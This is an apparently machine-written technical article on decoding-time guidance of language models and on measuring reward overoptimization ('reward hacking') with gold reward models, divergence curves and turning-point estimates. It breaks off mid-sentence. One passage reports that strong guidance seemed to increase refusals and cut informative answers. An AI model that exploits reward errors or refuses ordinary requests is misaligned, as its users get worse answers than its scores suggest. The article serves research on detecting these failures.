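# Measuring failures of decoding-time guidance with gold rewards, checkable tasks and model judges

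## How decoding-time guidance works and what counts as a failure

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Picking the tokens is called decoding. Decoding-time guidance uses an outside signal to change or select the model's output during generation, without retraining the model. The model being guided is called the base model, and the model that supplies the signal, usually a much smaller one, is called the guide.

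Decoding-time guidance is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a lot of compute, and people without access to a proprietary model's weights cannot tune it. A small guide takes little compute to train and can serve several base models. But the guide's signal is imperfect, and a method that optimizes it too strongly can make the text worse while the guide's score rises. Researchers have several ways to detect this, each with its own errors.

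The most familiar kind of guide is a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from comparisons. For a prompt $x$, annotators read two answers and mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. Training then adjusts the reward function $r$ to maximise

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first answer wins. Only the gap enters the formula, so the absolute level of a reward means nothing, and a score of 5 may be high from one reward model and low from another. The ranking is fallible too. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained a reward model on 112,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and it agreed with the human choice on about 75% of the validation pairs.

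The proxy reward is the score that a guidance method tries to raise. The gold signal is whatever a study treats as the true measure of quality, which may be a human rating, a correct answer, a verdict from another language model, or the output of a second reward model.

### Four ways to steer a frozen model

Best-of-n works on whole answers. It draws $n$ complete answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward:

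$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i = 1, \dots, n} r(x, y_i).$$

In best-of-$n$, the strength setting is $n$. There is no guidance at $n = 1$, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went as high as 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Best-of-$n$ returns an ordinary sample from the base model, so the text rarely becomes incoherent. The drawback is that the program discards $n - 1$ finished answers.

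Token scoring, the method of *ARGS*, intervenes at every step instead. The program takes the $k$ tokens to which the base model gives the highest probability, appends each in turn to the text so far, and runs the reward model on the resulting fragments. It then picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$s(v, x_{<t}) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v]),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prompt plus everything written before step $t$, and LM is the base model's own score. The strength setting is the weight $w$. Setting it to zero restores ordinary decoding; Khanov and colleagues mostly used $w = 1.5$ with ten candidate tokens.

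If the base model's score is a log-probability, and the program samples instead of taking the maximum, this rule multiplies each token's original probability by $\exp(w \cdot r)$ and rescales, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that applies the same kind of reweighting to whole answers. A base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user's rewards for these answers are 1 and 2, respectively. At strength 1, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 0.23. Widening the gap between the rewards from one to three, which has the same effect as tripling the strength, raises it to 0.69. Mild guidance can therefore leave a strong tendency of the base model nearly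 unchanged, which tempts users to increase the strength.

Token scoring is awkward because the reward model was trained on complete answers but is applied to fragments. Controlled decoding, a related method that Wang and colleagues also test, trains a separate function to predict the finished answer's reward from a fragment.

Logit arithmetic needs no reward model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning; Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning. It runs three models side by side: the large base model $M$, a small untuned model $M^-$, and a tuned version of that small model, $M^+$. At each step it adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's:

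$$\tilde{s} = s_M + \alpha\,(s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}).$$

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The small tuned model puts its probability on cities, but not reliably on the right one. The large untuned model gives the right city more probability than the wrong one, but also gives high probability to a year. The difference between the small tuned and untuned models is high for places and low for years, and adding it to the large model's logits gives the right city the highest probability.

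Why should a difference of logits act as a reward? Mitchell and colleagues start from the usual objective of preference training, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from the untuned one's. The solution has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

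with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the untuned model and $\pi^*$ the tuned one. Read backwards, the equation gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Any tuned model and its untuned version therefore define an implicit reward, and logit arithmetic transfers that reward from a small pair to a large base model. The derivation concerns whole answers. To generate text, the method has to rescale the probabilities at every token, and that is an approximation.

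The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. Liu and colleagues left it at 1 in their main experiments, as did Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. Zhang and colleagues used a guide with 1.5 billion parameters to draw long step-by-step reasoning from a base model with 32 billion. Some papers write the multiplier as $1/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger guidance. Running the extra models cut Zhang and colleagues' generation speed by about a quarter, a slowdown they expect parallel computation to remove. The subtraction also requires all three models to share a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement by matching similar tokens across vocabularies, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids it by doing the arithmetic on bytes.

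Chunk-level beam search uses the same pair of small models but leaves the base model's probabilities untouched. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, keep a set of $W$ partial answers. From each, the base model samples $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens. The small models then score all $WK$ candidates by

$$\log \pi^*(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x),$$

where $y'$ is the answer so far. The program keeps the best $W$, discards the others and repeats until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest score. With $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and $L = 5$, a common choice in the paper, it compares sixteen candidates every five tokens. The strength settings are the beam width $W$, the number of continuations $K$ and the chunk length $L$: more candidates and shorter chunks steer harder. Best-of-n is the limiting case of a single beam and a chunk as long as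 the answer. Because the small models read finished text, the base model may have a different vocabulary, or sit behind a commercial interface that reveals no probabilities.

### Four ways for guidance to fail

All of these methods search for high scores, which can come from scoring errors as well as from quality. Suppose a reward model scores a few confident but wrong answers too highly. Four samples may include none of these answers, but a thousand probably include one, and best-of-n will return it. Gao and colleagues use the word overoptimization for what can follow, when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold signal falls. Many later papers call this reward hacking. It can be detected by measuring both the proxy reward and the gold signal at increasing strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the strength at which the gold signal peaks the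 hacking threshold; a more neutral name is the turning point.

A shortfall in gold reward does not by itself amount to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. It rises half as fast if the gold reward and the noise have equal variance. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be concentrated in the answers the search favours.

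Sources disagree about how often that happens. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods. This is too strong, because the analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also allows the gold reward to move in one direction throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a harmless error. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks responses correctly, so the error cannot hurt best-of-n. Whether a given guide has a turning point within the usable range of strengths therefore has to be measured.

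Over-steering is a cruder failure, in which the guidance is so strong that the text degenerates and even the proxy reward of the finished answer falls. Khanov and colleagues saw their average reward rise with $w$ and then fall, even though the same reward model did the steering and the scoring. They guess that a high weight favours short-term reward, so the method picks the tokens that score best now, which together may make a poor answer. Logit arithmetic can fail in a similar way. An earlier version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang et al., 2025) mentions repetitive output when the method adds the difference at every step. Best-of-n avoids the fall in proxy reward because the best answer from a larger sample never scores lower on average.

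The signs of over-steering are easy to collect. Besides the proxy reward, Khanov and colleagues track diversity and coherence. Diversity is the product of three shares: the proportions of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer. Wang and colleagues treat over-steering and reward hacking as separate hazards, and choose a guidance strength just below the point where either begins.

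Guidance can also weaken abilities of the base model that are unrelated to the guide's purpose. A reward for polite, harmless answers doesn't measure arithmetic, for example, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of arithmetic ability. Comparing results on other tasks with and without guidance can reveal such losses. Sometimes the loss appears within a single task. When Liu and colleagues raised the guidance strength $\alpha$ on a set of misleading questions, the answers became more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$, perhaps because strong guidance made refusals more common.

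Another failure is guidance that does no better than the large model alone, which is easy to miss because a method can beat one of its components and lose to the other. On a set of programming problems, proxy-tuning raised a 13-billion-parameter model 32 points above its unguided score, but the model still scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter code model guiding it. Zhou and colleagues report the opposite case with chat models, where logit arithmetic and best-of-n mostly scored between the weak guide and the strong base model. Comparing the base model alone, the guide alone and the combination on the same prompts exposes the failure.

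The comparison with the base model must also be fair. Liu and colleagues gave their untuned base models no worked examples in the prompt, and these models often failed to address the question, so part of the measured gain may be due to format. Zhou and colleagues included examples in their baseline and gave best-of-n as many samples as their own search.

### Why a second signal is necessary

Except for over-steering, any of these failures can occur without showing in the guide's own score. When the same reward model both steers the text and grades it, a higher average score shows that the method raises its target, but not whether the target was a good one. If the reward model overrates an answer by mistake, that error makes the answer more likely to be selected and then raises its grade.

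Guidance by small language models has the same gap. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a method in which the guide supplies the next token whenever the base model's top probability is low. The paper uses the term "quality blindness" for the method's failure to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. Across nine models and six benchmarks, many pairings of guide and base model scored below the unguided base model. Pairings in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, and this warning sign can be checked without an answer key. But establishing the connection required benchmarks with known answers, and capping the guide's share of tokens at 15% did not fix the problem.

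Human raters would be the natural second signal, but Gao and colleagues judged them too expensive because the effects are small and a curve needs many points. They instead used a gold reward model, usually larger than the proxy, to stand in for human preferences and label the proxies' training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same arrangement, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Such an experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so it cannot show whether people would agree with that model.

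Other studies use a judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their method's outputs with those of rival methods, and took an average win-or-tie rate above 66% as a sign that reward hacking did not explain their gains. This inference is reasonable if GPT-4 and the reward model make different mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of answer, such as long and confident ones, the judge will repeat the reward model's error. The value of any second signal as a check depends on how independent its errors are of the guide's.

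| Instrument | What it costs | What it takes as truth |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic gold reward model | Labelling data and training proxies, then a scoring pass over every answer | The scores of one large reward model |
| Curve of reward against divergence | Generating answers at many strengths and scoring each batch twice | Whichever gold signal the curve plots |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Little beyond generation, once an answer key or test programs exist | The key or the tests |
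| Language-model judge | At least one call to a strong model per comparison | The judge's score or choice |
| Reward-model benchmark | A scoring pass over stored answers, with no guided text at all | Labels marking which stored answer is better |

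## Curves of reward against divergence and how to read them

To look for overoptimization, researchers measure the average proxy and gold rewards at many guidance strengths. They usually plot these rewards against the distance between the guided model and the base model, measured by the KL divergence. The strength setting would make a poor horizontal axis because it has no common scale across methods. It is a number of samples in best-of-n, a weight in token scoring and a multiplier in logit arithmetic. Equal steps in a setting also need not change the output equally. In best-of-n, going from one sample to 16 changes the result a great deal, but going from 985 to 1,000 hardly changes it.

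### Distance in nats

For a prompt $x$, let $p$ be the base model's distribution over complete answers and $q$ the guided model's. The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable guidance makes each answer, taken over answers drawn from the guided model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the guided and unguided distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

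An example in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) shows how large a nat of divergence is. If guidance amounts to sampling from the base model until an answer falls into a chosen set, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's probability. At one nat, the base model's answers fall into the set 37% of the time, and at ten nats, about once in 22,000 attempts.

Divergence, measured in nats, shows how much the output has changed, whether for better or worse. Gao and colleagues point out that a change unrelated to the reward would increase the divergence but leave both reward curves flat. They also found that divergence grows at different rates under different methods, so it is safest to use it for comparing settings of a single method.

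For best-of-n there is a formula that needs only $n$. Replace each answer's proxy reward with its percentile $u$, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. The percentile of one random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Putting this into the definition gives

$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

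The divergence for best-of-n is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$, 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 at $n = 60{,}000$. After the first few samples, each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

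The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if every draw is bad, so for large $n$ it almost always returns the good one. The good answer's probability can at most double, from one half to nearly one, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and grows without limit. It is too high because its derivation treats percentiles as continuous, as if no two draws could be the same answer.

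The size of this error depends on how often the base model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. If no single answer has probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This is negligible for long free-form text, because an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total probability below $10^{-30}$. For short factual answers, the error can be large. If the highest-scoring answer has probability $\varepsilon$, the true divergence levels off near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ once $n$ is well above $1/\varepsilon$. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at around 20 samples when they gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

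Their replacement uses the base model's probability $\varepsilon$ for whichever answer best-of-n selected:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, this estimate reduces to the old formula, and when $n\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Its average over selected answers was at least the true divergence in tens of thousands of random numerical cases, but nobody has proved that this always holds.

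The old formula places points on published curves too far to the right, but it doesn't change their heights or the value of $n$ at the peak. If a report says that gold reward peaked "at 5 nats" on short-answer questions, the model's behaviour may therefore have changed much less than it would at a true divergence of 5 nats.

### One pool of samples for the whole curve

The obvious way to measure best-of-n at $n = 1{,}000$, running it repeatedly and averaging the winners' gold rewards, uses 1,000 answers for each gold reward in the average. None of those answers helps estimate the result for $n = 500$.

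An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, describes a cheaper way. Draw one pool of $N$ answers to the prompt and sort them by proxy reward, from $S_1$, the lowest, to $S_N$, the highest. For any $n$ up to $N$, imagine every possible subset of $n$ answers and the winner of each. The answer at rank $i$ wins exactly those subsets whose other $n-1$ members rank below it, so the average gold reward over all subsets is

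$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} w_i\, R_{\text{gold}}(S_i), \qquad \text{with weights } w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

With four answers and $n = 2$, there are six subsets. The top answer ranks highest in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the lowest in none, so their weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. For $n = 3$, the top answer's weight rises to 3/4 and the second answer's is 1/4. Changing $n$ changes only the weights, so one pool with one set of gold scores yields the entire curve. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over repeated pools. Gao and colleagues used it for all their intermediate values of $n$.

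The right-hand end of such a curve can be noisy even when it looks smooth. The top answer's weight is always $n/N$, so with a pool of 1,000 the estimate for $n = 500$ puts half its weight on a single gold score per prompt, and only averaging over many prompts steadies it. Neighbouring points share nearly all their data, so their errors move together, and a smooth bump near the end may be noise.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, guard against this by counting a fall as real only if a 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the last point lies entirely above zero. They widen the interval because they pick the peak after seeing the curve. The precaution was useful in their simulations. For one type of error in the proxy, the curve should in theory flatten and never fall, but some simulated curves had small peaks in the middle, even with 20,000 sets of candidates per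 curve.

The proxy curve needs less attention because, on the percentile scale, the average proxy score under best-of-n is $n/(n+1)$ for any reward model, provided there are no ties. The curve rises the same way for a perfect reward model as for one that assigns scores at random.

A gold curve can also overstate quality when the gold reward is itself a learned model. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, as its gold signal. This model predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. The researchers expected it to be too optimistic at large enough $n$, because strong enough selection will eventually find answers that both reward models overrate.

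### Divergence for token-level guidance

Token scoring and logit arithmetic have no counterpart to the best-of-n formula, because the distance they travel depends on the prompt, the guide and the text written so far. The divergence does split into steps. For whole answers it equals the expected sum, over the positions in the answer, of the divergence between the two next-token distributions:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

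Small shifts in the next-token distribution add up over a response. If guidance shifts each distribution by 0.05 nats, the total divergence reaches 10 nats over 200 tokens. A guide that favours longer answers therefore increases the total even if it doesn't shift each distribution any further.

The simplest way to estimate the divergence is to generate answers with guidance and average $\log(q/p)$ over them. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and a small batch can give a negative number even though the true divergence is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position of the sampled text and adding these up. The result is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. It also takes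 little extra computation, particularly in logit arithmetic, where the program already has both distributions at every step.

One experiment compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model before and after tuning it to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the simple average had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the position-by-position version 0.11. A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 to keep the estimates positive, did much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It adds $p/q - 1$ to each term, and $p/q$ becomes enormous when the tuned model happens to write something to which the original model gives a far higher probability. Strong guidance creates the same situation, so a study that uses this estimator may misplace its points most where the guidance is strongest.

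All of this assumes that the program samples its tokens. If it always takes the top-scoring token, as *ARGS* does, each prompt has only one possible answer, and the divergence is minus the logarithm of the base model's probability for that answer. For a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7, that is 71 nats. The divergence is about as large when the guide's weight is zero, so a curve of reward against divergence is not very informative for such a method.

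Chunk-level beam search lies between these cases. Beirami and colleagues extend their upper bound to methods that choose the best of several continuations chunk by chunk. With a single beam and four continuations per chunk, the best-of-n formula limits the divergence to 0.64 nats per chunk. A 100-token answer has 20 five-token chunks, so its divergence can be at most 12.7 nats, which is more than best-of-n reaches with 60,000 samples. The true figure is probably well below that, because short continuations often repeat.

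Most of these estimates require the base model's probabilities, which a commercial interface may hide. The best-of-n formula still works because it needs only $n$, but without the probabilities nobody can check how loose it is. Even methods designed for such models may depend on probabilities. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model by adding a bias to its logits, and to estimate the right bias it divides by the base model's probability for each sampled token. When divergence can't be estimated, reward can still be plotted against the strength setting, as Wang and colleagues do with $1/\beta$. If the divergence rises steadily with the setting, this stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally but cannot create or remove a peak. However, the locations of two methods' peaks can no longer be compared.

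### The shapes a curve can take

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* formally defines the rise and fall for methods with a setting $\theta$, where increasing $\theta$ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a value $\theta^\dagger$ such that the expected true reward at every higher setting is lower than at $\theta^\dagger$. This value is the hacking threshold, or turning point.

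The paper's main theorem says that the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It has three conditions:

- Raising $\theta$ must always shift probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring answers. Formally, for any setting $\theta'$ above $\theta$, the ratio $p_{\theta'}(x)/p_{\theta}(x)$ must grow with the score $x$.
- The rate at which $\log p_\theta(x)$ changes with $\theta$ must be continuous in $x$ and increase with it.
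- The true reward must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n satisfies the first two conditions. Its density at percentile $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. Raising $n$ from $n_1$ to $n_2$ therefore multiplies the density by $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$, which increases with $u$. The derivative of the log density with respect to $n$ is $1/n + \log u$, which also increases with $u$.

The curve of true reward can then take four shapes: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising and then falling, or falling and then rising. The paper calls the last shape "reward grokking".

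The theorem is too broad because some bounded rewards produce more than one turn. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for the rest. The expected reward under best-of-n is $0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. It starts at 0.40, peaks at 0.61 for $n = 3$, falls to 0.05 near $n = 45$, and rises to 0.63 by $n = 1{,}000$. A researcher who stopped at $n = 100$ would report a collapse, and one who compared only $n = 3$ with $n = 1{,}000$ would report a small gain. The proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $\theta$.

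Gui and colleagues supply a condition that does hold. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile $u$. The expected reward under best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

and $V$ can have no more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ never falls, neither does $V$. If $Q$ rises to one peak and then declines, $V$ has at most one peak too. Best-of-n can smooth a turn away but cannot add one. In the counterexample $Q$ jumps up, down and up again, so nothing prevents $V$ from turning twice.

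Whether $Q$ bends down at the top depends on the proxy's largest errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a proxy equal to a bounded true reward plus independent noise. Normally distributed noise again lets the curve keep rising, here towards the best possible reward. With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, the curve levels off above the base model's average. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and the curve falls back to the base model's average. If the errors are normal but not independent of the true reward, and are largest for the worst answers, best-of-n can end up below random selection.

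### A worked example

Suppose the proxy percentile is $u$ and the true reward is $3u - 2u^2$. The true reward rises with the proxy up to the 75th percentile, where it is 1.125, and then declines to 1 at the top. The proxy is therefore right about most answers and somewhat wrong about its favourites. Since the average of $u$ under best-of-n is $n/(n+1)$ and the average of $u^2$ is $n/(n+2)$, the expected true reward is

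$$V(n) = \frac{3n}{n+1} - \frac{2n}{n+2}.$$

| $n$ | Divergence (nats) | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.067 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.071 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.071 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 1.046 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 1.014 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.00 | 1.001 |

In a sweep over $n = 1$, 2 and 4, the proxy and true rewards both rise. The gains shrink, but they would also shrink under a perfect proxy, so these points give no sign that the true reward will later fall. The true reward peaks at $n = 5$ and 6, then gradually declines towards 1.0 while the proxy reward keeps rising.

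A longer sweep could miss the fall too, because the true reward drops by only 0.026 between the peak and $n = 16$. If the true rewards of individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.5, a researcher with separate batches at the two settings would need about 3,000 answers in each to make that drop twice its standard error. At $n = 1{,}000$ the proxy is overoptimized, yet the average true reward is still well above the base model's 0.833. Readers can tell whether guidance past the peak is worse than no guidance only if the curve includes $n = 1$.

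The closer the errors lie to the top of the proxy's ranking, the larger $n$ must be before a fall becomes visible. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of answers can change the average reward at $n$ by at most $n\delta$ times the range of the reward. With $n = 256$, a flaw in the top one in 10,000 can therefore shift the average by no more than 2.6% of the range. At $n = 10{,}000$, it could shift the average by more than half the range. A curve that rises all the way to the size of the pool may therefore still fall beyond it. In one of their simulations, Student's t noise with 30 degrees of freedom must eventually return the average true reward to the base model's level, but the true reward was still rising at $n = 512$, where the sweep ended.

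### Finding the turning point

Locating the peak takes samples of the true reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* the procedure, called HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the setting at which a little more guidance neither helps nor hurts. For best-of-n this means solving

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0,$$

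where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. For the worked example the solution is $n = 5.46$, which is why 5 and 6 tie. The paper suggests a language-model judge or an expensive reward model as the source of true scores, for a one-time calibration. The answer is then only as good as that source. And because the search relies on there being a single turning point, it could settle on the bottom of a valley in a case like the two-turn counterexample.

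The same paper applies this to two relatives of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice does not depend on the reward, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson runs ordinary best-of-n with a random number of samples, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward.

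The first experiment used a deliberately flawed proxy reward. A Pythia model with about a billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy copied these scores up to the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile and reversed them above it, so that the best summaries received the lowest scores in that range. As $n$ increased towards 1,000, the true reward rose and then fell for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in expected reward from around $n = 50$. The experiment confirms that HedgeTune can find a peak that is known to exist, but it doesn't show how often real reward models have one.

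The second experiment used trained proxies, each with 44 million parameters. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the gold reward, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the answers. The researchers trained proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with accurate labels and with 25% label noise, using four random seeds for each combination. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell, and an ordinary search over $n$ or $\lambda$ was enough to stop near the peak. When a proxy disagreed with AlpacaRM from the start, the best setting was no guidance. The rise and fall can therefore occur without being deliberately built into the proxy, at least with very small proxies and partly noisy labels.

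Can the turning point be found without true scores? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a way for questions with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Accuracy rises at first if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. What happens at large $n$ depends on which group's top scores grow faster. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

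$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

$n^\star$ gives the scale of the turn rather than the exact peak, and it is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With means one unit apart, a difference of 0.5 puts $n^\star$ at about 7, and 0.25 puts it near 3,000. Modest errors in estimating the spread can therefore move the predicted turn from well inside a sweep to far outside it.

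To estimate $n^\star$ without an answer key, Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the reward scores for a prompt and assume the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. This is reasonable for a decent reward model. But if the model scores incorrect answers higher on average, the method swaps the two groups, and the estimate may lead to more sampling when every extra sample does harm.

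The formula also gives each prompt its own turning point, which makes a curve averaged over prompts harder to interpret. The average can keep rising after reward has started to fall on a minority of prompts, and it can peak at a setting that is best for none of them.

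## Experiments with a synthetic gold reward model

All of these calculations need true scores, and a single curve may need hundreds of thousands of them. The scores usually come from a gold reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that nearly all earlier experiments on overoptimization were synthetic in this sense, partly because human raters are too slow to score outputs while an experiment runs.

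### A model in place of the annotators

The design follows ordinary reward-model training, except that a gold reward model replaces the human annotators. Researchers usually choose a gold model that has already been trained on human comparisons. The base model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the gold model scores each answer. The higher-scoring answer in each pair is labeled as preferred. Researchers then train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels alone, without the gold scores. For the test, the base model writes thousands of answers to each new prompt. For each value of $n$, the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, and the gold model scores the chosen answer.

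With this design, researchers can change one factor, such as the proxy's size or the number of labels, while keeping the definition of a good answer fixed. The proxy's errors also arise from training, as they would in a real system. The first test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* instead created errors by reversing the proxy's top scores.

The design comes from Gao and colleagues. They took their gold model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The gold model has 6 billion parameters, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and set aside a tenth for validation. In each comparison, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better, however small the margin. Reward models have no natural zero, so they shifted each reward model's scores to make the base model's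 average zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the unguided base model's average.

One of the prompts is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$, the selected answer was about a tornado. It had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$, the selected answer was a sentence about water getting into potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model thus scored a wrong answer above the right one, so the change from sponge to pothole counts as an improvement in this experiment.

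### The two fitted curves

Individual prompts jump about like this, but the averages over many prompts were smooth. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward followed

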